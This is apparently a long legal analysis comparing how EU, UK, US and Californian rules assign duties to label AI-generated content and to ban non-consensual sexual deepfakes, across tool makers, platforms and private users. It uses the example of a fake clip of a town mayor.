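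In India, the group member would tell the platform in good faith that the clip is not synthetic. Nishith Desai Associates noted that the 2025 draft had no penalty for a false declaration, and the final rule 4(1A) does not add one. The platform might still suspend the account under its own terms. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, which summarises the ministry's guidance, lists suspension among the possible responses when users break the rules or a platform's terms. The deemed-failure clause applies to platforms only if they acted knowingly. Users have no matching protection, even though the group member lacks the detection tools that a platform has.

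Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a declaration only from people who know, or have good reason to suspect, that AI made the content. Platforms could let people answer "I don't know", and those who learned the truth later could have a short time to correct their posts. This would be much fairer to the group member, but it would also reward people who avoid asking where a clip came from. And if the mark had been lost, the parents in the group might cancel their swimming lessons before anyone had a duty to warn them.

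## The view that tool makers and platforms should carry the duties

A group member who posts Ana's clip in good faith cannot declare that it is AI-generated if they don't know that it is. The company behind the video tool knows that its system makes such clips, and a platform could check the file when someone uploads it. On this view, private people can stay exempt as long as toolmakers and platforms have duties. The tool marks the clip when Ana generates it, her family uses the file as they like, and a platform detects the mark and shows strangers a label.

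EU law makes the first step compulsory but leaves the last one largely to platforms. California has legislated for both.

### Why the duty starts with the tool

The private-use exemption covers only deployers, so even the tool in the European Commission's Christmas card example must mark its pictures. Under paragraph 11 of the final guidelines, providers must meet their duties throughout the system's life, whoever uses it.

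A duty on the tool maker doesn't depend on Ana's motives, her income or her account settings, and nobody has to decide when her exemption ended. The tool adds the mark before anyone knows whether the clip will leave the family chat. Her relatives can't see the mark, so it doesn't spoil the joke.

The mark does not have to identify her either. In paragraph 94, the Commission explains that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. This partly answers the objection that marks under India's rules could help governments trace people.

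Because a mark is useless if nobody can read it, the guidelines require providers both to mark their output and to give viewers a way to detect the mark.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 requires effective marks but does not name a method. The details are in a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, which the European Commission released on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists 103 signatories to the section for providers as of 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that has not signed must still mark its output and prove in some other way that its methods are good enough, and it can expect more questions from the authorities.

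*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that no single marking technique is currently good enough for most content that can spread online. Signatories therefore commit to at least two layers of marking for pictures, sound, video and text in file formats that can carry metadata. One is digitally signed metadata, with a time stamp where possible. The other is an invisible watermark, which is harder to separate from the content than metadata is. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

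Companies may also keep logs or digital fingerprints of what their systems produce, but these are not enough on their own. Users must have control over what the company logs and how long it keeps the data. The Code expressly creates no general commitment to store prompts, so a company need not keep Ana's description of the mayor in case someone later asks who wrote it.

Private people often pass a file through several apps, and Measure 1.2 deals with this. If Ana puts an already marked picture into a second tool, that tool should keep the existing metadata as far as technically feasible, with exceptions for legitimate processing such as security audits. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools for circumventing marks. But the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve marks there. Google and Meta both signed the provider section, and the Code does not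 oblige either company to keep the marks on videos people upload to its platforms.

Companies must offer detection for free, although one with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. Anyone in the neighbourhood group could then upload Ana's clip, learn whether the tool made it, and download a signed copy of the result. The company must delete the uploaded clip straight afterwards.

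This helps people who are already suspicious. The parents who believe that the pool is closing have no reason to look for a detector, and a suspicious neighbour may not know which company's detector to try. Shared watermarks would make that choice easier. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes partnerships with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI over SynthID, Google's watermarking technology. The Commission accepts company-specific detectors only until there is a standard one that works for every provider's marks.

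### How terms of use reach people the law exempts

Signatories must prohibit the intentional removal of metadata marks, or tampering with them, in their terms of use or in the system's documentation. The prohibition covers deployers "or any other third party" and has no exception for private use. Ana accepts the company's terms when she opens an account. If she then strips the metadata from her clip, she breaks no rule in the AI Act, but she may breach her contract, and the company could close her account.

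This creates a narrow private duty where the statute has none. Ana must leave the metadata alone, but she does not have to add a caption. The prohibition covers only intentional removal of metadata, not of the watermark, so she does not violate it if a chat app drops the metadata when she sends the file.

The prohibition also binds fewer people than its wording suggests. Ana's cousin never opened an account with the company, and a contract doesn't normally bind someone who hasn't agreed to it. If the company puts the prohibition only in its technical documentation, it may not bind Ana either. For open-source systems, alerting users to the practice in the documentation is enough. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that signatories cannot guarantee that those further down the chain will comply.

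Another measure in the Code might do more for viewers. It encourages providers to offer an option to put a visible label on the output, which "deployers and other users", including private users, may apply at their own discretion. Ana could tick a box before sending the clip, and the label would still be there when her cousin forwarded it. But providers do not have to offer the option, and she would not have to use it.

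### What the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms

The AI Act has little effect on platforms and broadcasters that spread a private person's clip, since passing it on does not make them deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help viewers recognise AI content. The Act does not make them liable if they don't, though other rules may. Paragraph 17 of the guidelines gives the example of a broadcaster that shows a private person's deepfake in a programme and may have to label it under other laws or professional codes.

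The closest EU rule for platforms is in the Digital Services Act. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators that works with the Commission, explains that the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create in areas such as elections, public health and fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce them.

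Article 35(1)(k), in the Council of the EU's text of the law, describes one such measure. A platform can make realistic but false images, audio and video "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to indicate such content themselves. The measure is broader than the AI Act's labelling duty because it also covers fakes made without AI. It does not distinguish between private and professional makers.

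However, point (k) is in a list that begins "Such measures may include, where applicable". The binding duty is to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the platform has identified. A platform that finds a serious risk of fake videos before an election would need a good reason not to label them. A single clip about a small town's swimming pool is unlikely to be a systemic risk, and the platform could leave it unlabelled without breaking the law.

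Penalties can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but enforcement has only begun. The European Board for Digital Services reports that the first decision finding a breach of the risk assessment rules came on 28 May 2026. It was against the marketplace Temu and concerned illegal products, not AI content. The Board also reports that some platforms have introduced labels and watermarks for AI content or joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains an open standard for provenance metadata. The Board does not yet endorse any of these measures as good practice.

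The neighbourhood group may be outside these rules. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, and its recitals treat a group as public only if new members are admitted automatically. If an administrator approves each new member, 200 people can watch the clip before any platform duty could apply.

### Platforms' own disclosure rules

Platforms have their own reasons for wanting labels, and their terms already bind many people whom the AI Act exempts. TikTok introduced a disclosure requirement for realistic AI content in 2023. In February 2024, Meta announced that it would require people to disclose when photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio they post was digitally created or altered. In March 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic content that they had made or meaningfully altered with AI or similar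 tools. All three rules apply whether or not the person posting earns money.

Łabuz predicted that platforms would fill the gap in the Act in this way. That rule would require anyone who posted the pool clip on YouTube to disclose that it was synthetic, even if the Commission regarded the maker as a private user. Because the consequences are also contractual, a platform can add a label itself, remove the video or suspend the account, but it cannot fine anyone.

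Companies can adapt their rules quickly, and the rules apply to whoever posts the clip, even if someone else made it. But companies can also relax the rules quickly, and viewers have no right to insist on a label that only a platform's terms require. A rule in the terms of use is also weak evidence of how often platforms label such posts, which has to be measured.

### California's rules for both ends of the chain

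California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to the full version of this view. The state passed it in 2024 as SB 942 and amended it in October 2025 through AB 853. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and it does not require ordinary users to label content.

Among tool makers, the Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the content, give users the option of adding a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.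 The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

AB 853 moved the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day that Article 50 began to apply in the EU. It also added duties for large online platforms from 1 January 2027. The law covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines that exceeded two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. They must check whether content carries provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. Makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from 2028.

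The table compares how these rules would apply to Ana's clip.

| Rule | The company behind the tool | The platform | Ana, as a private user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must mark the clip and make the mark detectable | Encouraged to preserve and show marks | No duty |
| Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | Not covered as a tool maker | May label, if very large, to reduce a systemic risk | No duty |
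| California | Must mark the clip and offer a visible label, if the tool is large enough | Must read and show provenance data from 2027, if large enough | No duty |
| Platforms' own terms | Not covered | Decides what to require and enforce | Often has to disclose realistic AI content if she posts it |

California's platform duty applies only if the data is still in the file. Platforms do not have to look for unmarked fakes or, unlike large platforms in India, ask users whether content is AI-generated. If the cousin's chat app drops the metadata, the platform may have nothing to show. The duty also covers mass messaging platforms, which could help because some of the services that handle the file earlier would have to keep the data too. The EU has no equivalent duty.

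### *Russmedia* and the duty to check before publication

The CJEU has gone further than labelling in one kind of case. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a marketplace run by the Romanian company Russmedia Digital. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the advertisement falsely stated that a woman was offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. The company removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, and it remained available there.

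The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, even though a user had placed it. One reason was that the advertisement reached the public only through the marketplace. Another was that the company's terms of use reserved the right to copy, distribute, change and pass on users' content, so the company was publishing the advertisement for its own commercial purposes as well as the advertiser's. Terms of use can extend a tool maker's rules to Ana, but in this case they also increased the company's responsibility.

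FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a case record from the EU's fundamental rights agency, shows that the Grand Chamber treated the marketplace and the advertiser as joint controllers in its ruling of 2 December 2025. The platform's responsibility therefore adds to the user's. The platform should remain responsible even when the user is exempt, because the household exemption covers only individuals.

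According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025), a marketplace in this position must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before they are published. Sensitive data includes information about someone's health, sex life or political opinions. The marketplace must then check whether the person placing the advertisement is the person it describes. If not, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies. The claim about the woman was untrue, but that was no defence. This matters for deepfakes because their content is usually false.

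The marketplace must also adopt robust security measures to prevent others from copying and redistributing such advertisements, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. No site can stop a visitor from taking a screenshot, but the GDPR requires only that security measures be appropriate. The court wanted prevention because even removal within an hour had come too late in this case.

Russmedia had invoked the rule that protects hosting companies from liability for content they don't know to be illegal. The court held that this rule does not override the GDPR, and Reed Smith read the judgment as applying equally to the newer liability exemptions in the Digital Services Act. If so, a platform could no longer avoid liability by acting promptly after a complaint, at least where sensitive data are involved.

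Commentators disagree about how far this extends beyond marketplaces. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, notes that some saw the ruling as reshaping the duties of online companies, while others doubted that its points applied more widely. LexBlog urges caution because the case involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and a particular kind of service. That caution seems right for Ana's clip. A fake announcement about a swimming pool probably reveals nothing sensitive about the mayor, so the platform would have no clear duty under *Russmedia* to check it in advance. A fake speech that gave him extreme political opinions would be a harder case.

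*Russmedia* is also an awkward model for a labelling rule. The court wanted the marketplace to keep an unlawful advertisement offline, whereas a label lets lawful content stay up with a warning. Verifying who is in a picture and who is posting it would be excessive just to decide whether to add a label, and it would make anonymous posting much harder.

### Tools outside the rules

Critics can point out that people who want to deceive will choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. The rules don't cover every such tool. Open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but paragraph 24 of the European Commission's guidelines exempts open-source components, including models that are not complete systems. Someone with moderate skill can download such a model and run it at home. Providers outside the EU may also be exempt if their tools are not on the EU market and their output reaches it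 only through incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use.

The private-use exemption also fits home-built tools poorly, because it covers only deployers and so relies on somebody else having made the tool. If Ana assembled a video generator from a downloaded model and used it for her joke, she might be a provider on a literal reading, and the Act does not exempt private providers from marking. If she never named the system, she could argue that she is not a provider, because a provider has to put a system into service under its own name or trademark. An authority is unlikely to pursue her in any case.

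Even a compliant tool may produce weaker marks on a home computer. The Code relaxes its requirements for protecting signing keys for systems that run locally, because a company can't keep a key secret on a machine it doesn't control. A user who extracts the key might be able to sign false metadata.

California has tried to narrow the first gap. From 2027, AB 853 prohibits sites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly providing any that do not add the required disclosures. This puts pressure on a few well-known sites, but people can still share models by other means.

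The objection also applies to a duty on individuals, because a person who seeks out an unmarked tool to deceive people would also lie on a declaration form. Duties on tool makers work best for people like Ana, who use a popular app and don't want to hide anything. These are also the people whose clips leak by accident.

### General monitoring and wrongful labels

The Digital Services Act forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on platforms to monitor what users store or send. A duty to check every upload for signs of AI could come close to such an obligation. In *Russmedia*, the CJEU did not regard compliance with the GDPR as general monitoring, but the case concerned a marketplace's duties over sensitive data, not a search for AI content in everyone's posts.

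The objection is much weaker against a duty to read marks. Software can look for a standard signal in a file without judging what the video shows or whether it is lawful, and large platforms already match uploads automatically against known images of child abuse. But to find unmarked AI content, a platform has to analyse the picture or sound itself and estimate how it was made. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider this kind of forensic detection mature enough to meet the AI Act's requirements in June 2026. A rule modelled on California's, which requires platforms to show the provenance data they find, would avoid most of the intrusion and guesswork.

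Placing the duties on tool makers and platforms would not prevent every mistaken label, because a label can mislead even when the mark behind it is accurate. In 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after photographers complained that the original label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. The Commission's guidelines reduce this risk by exempting standard editing, such as removing red-eye or making minor colour corrections, from the marking duty, but they still require a mark when removing a person from a picture changes its meaning. Platforms could also make their labels more precise, since the Code encourages providers to record which operations a tool performed.

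A wrong label can discredit genuine footage, so people need a way to contest it, and existing procedures may not provide one. The Digital Services Act lets users challenge decisions such as removing a post, reducing its visibility or suspending an account, but a platform that only adds a label can argue that it has restricted nothing. A law that made platforms responsible for labels should also let users contest them.

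Labels also should not replace decisions about legality. Under paragraph 96 of the guidelines, a platform that receives a notice about illegal content must assess it regardless of any mark or label. If Ana's clip is defamatory, a caption saying that AI made it does not settle the mayor's complaint.

### Why a factory can be exempt from marking and a family cannot

The argument for exempting private people assumes that the tool will have marked the content before it reaches them. In paragraph 87 of its guidelines, the Commission accepts an exception to marking for some business uses. This seems unfair at first, because a manufacturer's AI system may produce unmarked engineering designs, while the tool that makes a family's Christmas card must mark every picture.

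An output must meet three conditions to qualify for the exception. It must be strictly technical, such as an industrial design or an internal production document. It must be intended only for a limited number of people, defined in advance and acting professionally within the organisations of the provider and the deployer. It must not be intended for anyone outside the company, and it must have safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as restricted access or an isolated storage system. Public and consumer-facing AI systems cannot qualify.

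Nothing stops the cousin from forwarding the clip, though a family could argue that its chat is just as closed because all five members know where the clip came from. When the tool generates the clip, the company behind it can't tell whether Ana will send it to five people or to 5,000. A realistic video of a mayor is also far more likely to deceive a stranger than a drawing of a gearbox.

The business exception can also fail if an employee leaks an unmarked file or a company classifies too much of its output as technical. A leaked gearbox drawing would do little harm to public debate, but an unmarked internal training video with a realistic fake of the chief executive could do much more harm, and it should not qualify as strictly technical.

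## The view that some content should have no private-use exemption

Data protection law usually doesn't apply if Ana's neighbour makes a humiliating video of her and shows it to nobody. On this view, if the video is sexual and realistic, he should not be able to rely on a private-use exemption at all, because he wrongs Ana when he makes it.

Removing the AI Act's exemption for him would achieve little by itself. He would become a deployer and have to label the video, but he could still keep it. People who hold this view therefore favour bans on making such content, sharing it or supplying the tools for it, whatever the person's motive or income. Recent laws include all three kinds of ban, which start to apply at different stages.

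### Why the harm might begin with making

The argument from consent is that Ana should decide whether anyone makes a sexual image with her face and body, so the neighbour wrongs her even if she never finds out. The European Parliament and Council take this position in the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. In the recitals, they describe intimate material made without consent as sexual violence and abuse, and say it puts dignity, personal autonomy and private life at risk.

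A second argument is that the file could leak. The neighbour might lose his phone, share an online storage account or quarrel with a friend who has seen the file. Once others have copied it, as in *Russmedia*, it is too late to delete the original. But this argument supports a duty to delete the file or store it safely about as well as a ban. It also applies to real intimate photographs that couples keep by mutual consent, which few people want to ban.

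The neighbour could also send the video to Ana alone and threaten to publish it unless she does what he wants. This would already cause serious harm, even if nobody else had seen the video. A rule that applies only once content is made public would miss this case unless it also covered threats.

### Making and requesting in England and Wales

England and Wales ban the creation of some intimate images, even for private use. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they consent. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, to be of an adult, and to show the person in an intimate state. The offence therefore doesn't cover an obvious pencil drawing. It also doesn't cover an edit of a real photograph that adds neither a new person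 nor any intimate detail.

The neighbour commits this offence even if he shows the image to nobody. Asking someone to make such an image, or accepting an offer to make one, is a second offence. It applies even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the person asked is. If the neighbour asks an online forum for a fake nude of Ana, he commits the second offence by posting the request. If he types the description into an AI tool instead, he probably commits the first offence, because the second concerns requests to other people.

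The accused has a defence if they can prove they had a reasonable excuse. The government must review how that defence works and publish the result within two years of the start date. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both, and the maximum prison term will rise to 51 weeks if a provision of an older Act comes into force.

An earlier, narrower version of the clause would have required an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification. Lord Ponsonby proposes it in the debates recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The final text makes consent the test instead of motive. The change matters most for images that stay private, because a maker who has shown an image to nobody could claim he was only trying out the software.

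### The Grok controversy

*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), which the government made on 15 January, brought section 138 into force on 6 February, after the Act had already become law. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the timing to the controversy over people using Grok, the social network X's AI tool, to generate edited sexualised images. Critics had already accused the government of moving too slowly. Olliers' *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* also credits public uproar, which implicated large technology platforms and showed how easily people could abuse such tools.

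Grok is available within X, so a user could make an image and publish it in the same place. The pool clip example depends on a long route from a family chat to a public account, but on X that route can almost disappear. UK law already largely covered publication. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 had made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, and expressly included deepfakes.

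The new offences apply to people who make or request the images, not to the company behind Grok. They do not cover images made before 6 February. Companies face separate rules. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine them up to 10% of global turnover for failing to detect or mitigate such images. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act adds an offence of supplying AI tools for the purpose of creating fake nudes. According to Kingsley Napley, this offence targets software designed to strip clothes from pictures, so it would be harder to use against a general-purpose tool.

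### Publication under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

American federal law waits until someone publishes. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025, uses the term "digital forgery" for an intimate image of an identifiable person that software has created or altered and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. Where the image shows an adult, a person commits an offence by knowingly publishing it through an online service if all of these conditions hold:

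- the person shown did not consent to publication
- they had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting
- the image does not depict a matter of public concern
- the publisher intends to cause harm, or the publication does cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor. For minors, the Act replaces these conditions with an intention to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery is also an offence if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. Exceptions cover good-faith disclosures to the police, in legal proceedings, and for medical, scientific or educational purposes, among others. Consent to making an image does not establish consent to publishing it.

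The neighbour can therefore make his video without breaking this Act. If he sends it to one friend, whether he breaks it depends on whether a private message counts as publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* says that speech on matters of public concern generally has stronger constitutional protection, which helps to explain the third condition. The Congressional Research Service also notes that courts read "interactive computer service" broadly enough to cover most online applications. A chat app is probably such a service, but that does not make every message on it a publication.

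The Act also gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a removal process. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

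The removal process protects Ana without anyone having to identify or prosecute the neighbour. It works less well for closed groups. Her request must contain enough information for the platform to find the image, and she may not be able to see it. The duty does not cover email. Platforms also have a reason to remove too much, since they are not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful.

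### The EU directive's condition on public access

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets minimum rules for national criminal law. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. In the Council of the EU's text, Article 5(1)(b) covers "producing, manipulating or altering and subsequently making accessible to the public" material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies only if the person did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause them serious harm. National law must set a maximum prison sentence of at least one year.

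Because of the words "and subsequently", point (b), read literally, covers only someone who both produces a video and publishes it. It therefore doesn't cover the neighbour, who only made the video, or his friend, who only leaked it. A court could still convict the friend under point (a), which covers publishing sexual material of a person regardless of who made it, if the court accepts that a fake depicts that person. Point (b) also omits the "intimate parts" that point (a) mentions, so a fake nude that shows no sexual activity may be outside the minimum.

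The definition of "public" is looser here than in the household exemption cases. Recital 18 refers to material potentially reaching "a number of persons", and courts should take the technology into account. Recital 26 has a stricter definition for online incitement to hatred, under which a group is public only if it admits new members without a human decision. Since lawmakers did not use that definition for sexual deepfakes, a court could treat sharing with a closed group of 200 people as public, though probably not sharing with a single friend.

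Article 5 also covers threats to publish that are meant to coerce the victim. It does not require member states to punish the neighbour for sending Ana the video only to humiliate her, though they may adopt stricter rules. Some member states legislated before the deadline. In France, for example, publishing synthetic intimate images has been a crime since 2024 (Zolynski, 2026, *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*).

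Denmark does not take part in the directive. A Danish proposal would protect people against realistic digital imitations, whether or not they are sexual, but it also depends on someone making the content available to the public. It could apply to the pool clip once the group member posts it, but would not apply to the neighbour's video while he keeps it to himself. There is more reason to limit a rule to published content when it covers every kind of imitation, because without that limit it would reach Ana's joke in the family chat.

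### The EU ban on tools

When the AI Act became law in 2024, its list of prohibited practices did not mention deepfakes. Zolynski calls the omission very controversial and doubts that sexual deepfakes could meet the strict conditions of the existing prohibitions. The European Commission left the subject out of the amendments it proposed in November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the new ban to the positions that the Council and the Parliament adopted in March 2026. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives the ban's start date as 2 December 2026.

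The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, such as for criminal investigations or testing a system's safeguards.

A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report. Unlike the British supply offence, this rule clearly covers general-purpose tools. If the Grok controversy happened again,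 the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, even if it never meant people to use the tool that way.

The ban might still not cover some of the images. The recitals exclude partly nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so an edit that only puts a woman in a bikini would usually be lawful under this provision. The recitals also exclude cartoonish bodies and accidental outputs.

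For users, the ban still contains the private-use exemption, because it applies only where "the deployer uses the system for the purpose of" making such material, and private users are not deployers. A man who regularly sells fake nudes is a deployer and breaks the ban, but the neighbour, who earns nothing, can argue that he is not a deployer.

The Commission's 2025 position that criminal activities are never purely personal would only partly solve this. It would help where national law already makes creating such images a crime. But in a country that adopts only the directive's minimum, making and keeping the video is not a crime, so the neighbour would stay exempt.

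The table applies these laws to the neighbour's video, assuming that Ana is an adult, has not consented and suffers serious harm from any publication. Several answers are inferences from the laws' wording.

| What the neighbour does | England and Wales | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Directive's minimum | EU tool ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the video and keeps it | Offence | No offence | No offence | Binds the tool's provider, probably not him |
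| Sends it to one friend | Offence | Uncertain | Probably no offence | Same |
| Posts it in a closed group of 200 | Offence | Probably an offence | Possibly an offence | Same |
| Posts it on a public account | Offence | Offence | Offence | Same |

### Interface's request to the Commission

In its consultation response of 3 June, Interface asked the Commission to close this gap for sexual deepfakes, even where the abuse stays in direct messages. The final guidelines do not close it, but they do address another point in the response, that a label cannot make illegal content legal. In paragraph 129, the Commission explains that the labelling duty does not imply that anyone may generate and spread unlawful deepfakes, and it gives non-consensual intimate images as an example. The neighbour therefore remains subject to any national criminal law that applies, but the guidelines do not make him a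 deployer.

Interface also asked for a broader exclusion than the draft it quoted. The draft excluded criminal activities, while Interface wanted the Commission to exclude "criminal and harmful conduct". The word "purely" gives some support for excluding criminal conduct. Excluding harmful conduct would have left the Commission to decide, without a vote by lawmakers, which lawful private acts are harmful enough to lose the exemption. The difference is small for threats, because the directive already requires member states to criminalise threats to publish that are meant to coerce. It matters more for images that someone makes and keeps.

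### Private fantasy

Opponents of a ban on making such content can object that it punishes something close to thought. The law generally lets people imagine whatever they like about a neighbour, write it in a diary or draw it. If an image never leaves its maker's phone, a critic can ask how making it wronged the person depicted any more than imagining it would have.

The English offence partly answers this by covering only images that look like photographs or films. A daydream cannot leak, and a stranger who saw an obvious drawing would not believe that Ana took part in the scene. But this reply depends on other people eventually seeing the image. Someone who thinks the neighbour wrongs Ana even if he deletes the file an hour later must rely on consent alone and explain why a photorealistic picture violates her consent when a detailed written fantasy does not. One answer is that he has used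 her likeness, often by giving the AI a photograph that she shared for another purpose. That is a real difference, though perhaps a small one on which to base a crime that can lead to prison.

The tool ban avoids most of this dispute because it requires companies to stop supplying a service and does not punish anyone for what they wanted to see. Supporters can justify it by the risk of leaks and threats across all of a tool's users, even if many of them would never have shown the images to anyone.

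### Proof and detection

An image that someone keeps private is hard to discover. Police may find it while investigating something else, or a partner may come across it, but routine enforcement would require searching private devices. DLA Piper regards enforcement in an anonymous digital world as the real test of the British law.

This kind of rule is still easier to enforce than a labelling rule. Ana has a strong reason to go to the police if she learns of the video, while nobody has much reason to report an unlabelled joke about a swimming pool. She can also give evidence on whether she consented, which is the central question. The consent test helps prosecutors too, because they do not have to prove the maker's motive.

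The time limit on prosecution may be a bigger obstacle. Prosecutors in England and Wales must bring a case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. If the video surfaces after four years, they can no longer charge the neighbour with making it, although whoever shares it may commit a new offence. Prosecutors may therefore use the ban on making such content mainly to add a charge after an image has leaked or a victim has received a threat.

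### Young offenders

A 15-year-old who makes a fake nude of a teacher commits the same offence in England and Wales as an adult would, because section 138 sets no age limit for offenders. If the fake nude is of a classmate, section 138 usually does not apply, because the image must appear to be of an adult. The case then falls under the more severe laws on child sexual abuse images. EU law has a similar overlap, which *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines by comparing Directive 2024/1385 with the older directive on child sexual abuse.

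Critics can fairly object that lawmakers wrote those laws with adult abusers in mind. A teenager may use a face-editing app for a prank and understand the harm only afterwards. But the classmate is also young, and she needs protection whatever the age of the person who made the image. Prosecutors can decline to charge a child, and a platform can still remove the picture. The tool ban may suit these cases best, because an app that refuses to make the image protects the classmate and keeps the teenager out of court.

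### Whether a label could help the victim

A label repairs much of the harm from most deepfakes because viewers learn that the scene never happened. A caption on the neighbour's video would correct the false belief that Ana had taken part, which could protect her reputation with an employer or relatives. But it would not undo the exposure, because she would know that colleagues had seen the video, even if they knew it was fake.

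A label could even weaken her position under American law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers forgeries that a reasonable person, viewing them "as a whole", could not distinguish from authentic images. A defendant might argue that a large caption saying "made with AI" takes the video outside that definition, though a court could reject this because the body and face remain indistinguishable from real ones. The EU's tool ban is clearer because, under its recitals, realism depends on whether the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, however unrealistic the context.

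## Who is responsible at each stage of spread

Ana's clip of the mayor shows nothing sexual, so the bans on intimate deepfakes do not cover it, and the people it might fool depend on ordinary transparency rules. *Drowning in AI Slop* explains that in the EU, the AI Act's duties arise when someone generates content, and the Digital Services Act's arise when a platform spreads it. The cousin, the group member, and any broadcaster or political party that later picks up the clip neither generate it nor run a platform.

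### In the family chat and the neighbourhood group

When Ana makes the clip, the company behind the video tool must mark it. She does not have to label it, and the GDPR's household exemption should cover her message to five relatives. Her relatives have no duties either, and they would learn nothing new from a label.

The cousin then forwards the clip to 200 people, most of whom have never met Ana. He still has no duty under the AI Act, since passing on the clip does not make him a deployer. The European Commission explains in paragraph 16 of its final guidelines that people in his position had no authority over the use of the AI system that generated the content. The Commission also encourages preserving marks and labels, but this is probably not meant for people like him, because its examples are hosting companies, platforms and broadcasters, and in paragraph 17 it makes a similar request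 of others who act professionally.

Data protection law may impose further duties on him. If the group counts as an open audience, he becomes a data controller and needs a legal basis for sharing a video of the mayor.

The group's administrator could delete the clip or tell members that it is fake. Recital 27 of the Digital Services Act, in the Council of the EU's text, suggests that moderators of large closed groups should help prevent the spread of illegal content. However, a recital creates no duty by itself, and a missing label alone does not make the clip illegal.

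### When a group becomes public

Article 3(k) of the Digital Services Act defines dissemination to the public as making information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties" at the request of the person who provided it. Under recital 14, information counts as disseminated to the public if people in general can easily access it, even if nobody does. Emails and private messages do not count because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients, but posts in public groups and open channels can. A group that people have to join is public only if admission is automatic, without a human decision.

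Ana's family chat is therefore private, and a channel that anyone can follow is public. The neighbourhood group is private if its administrator approves each new member.

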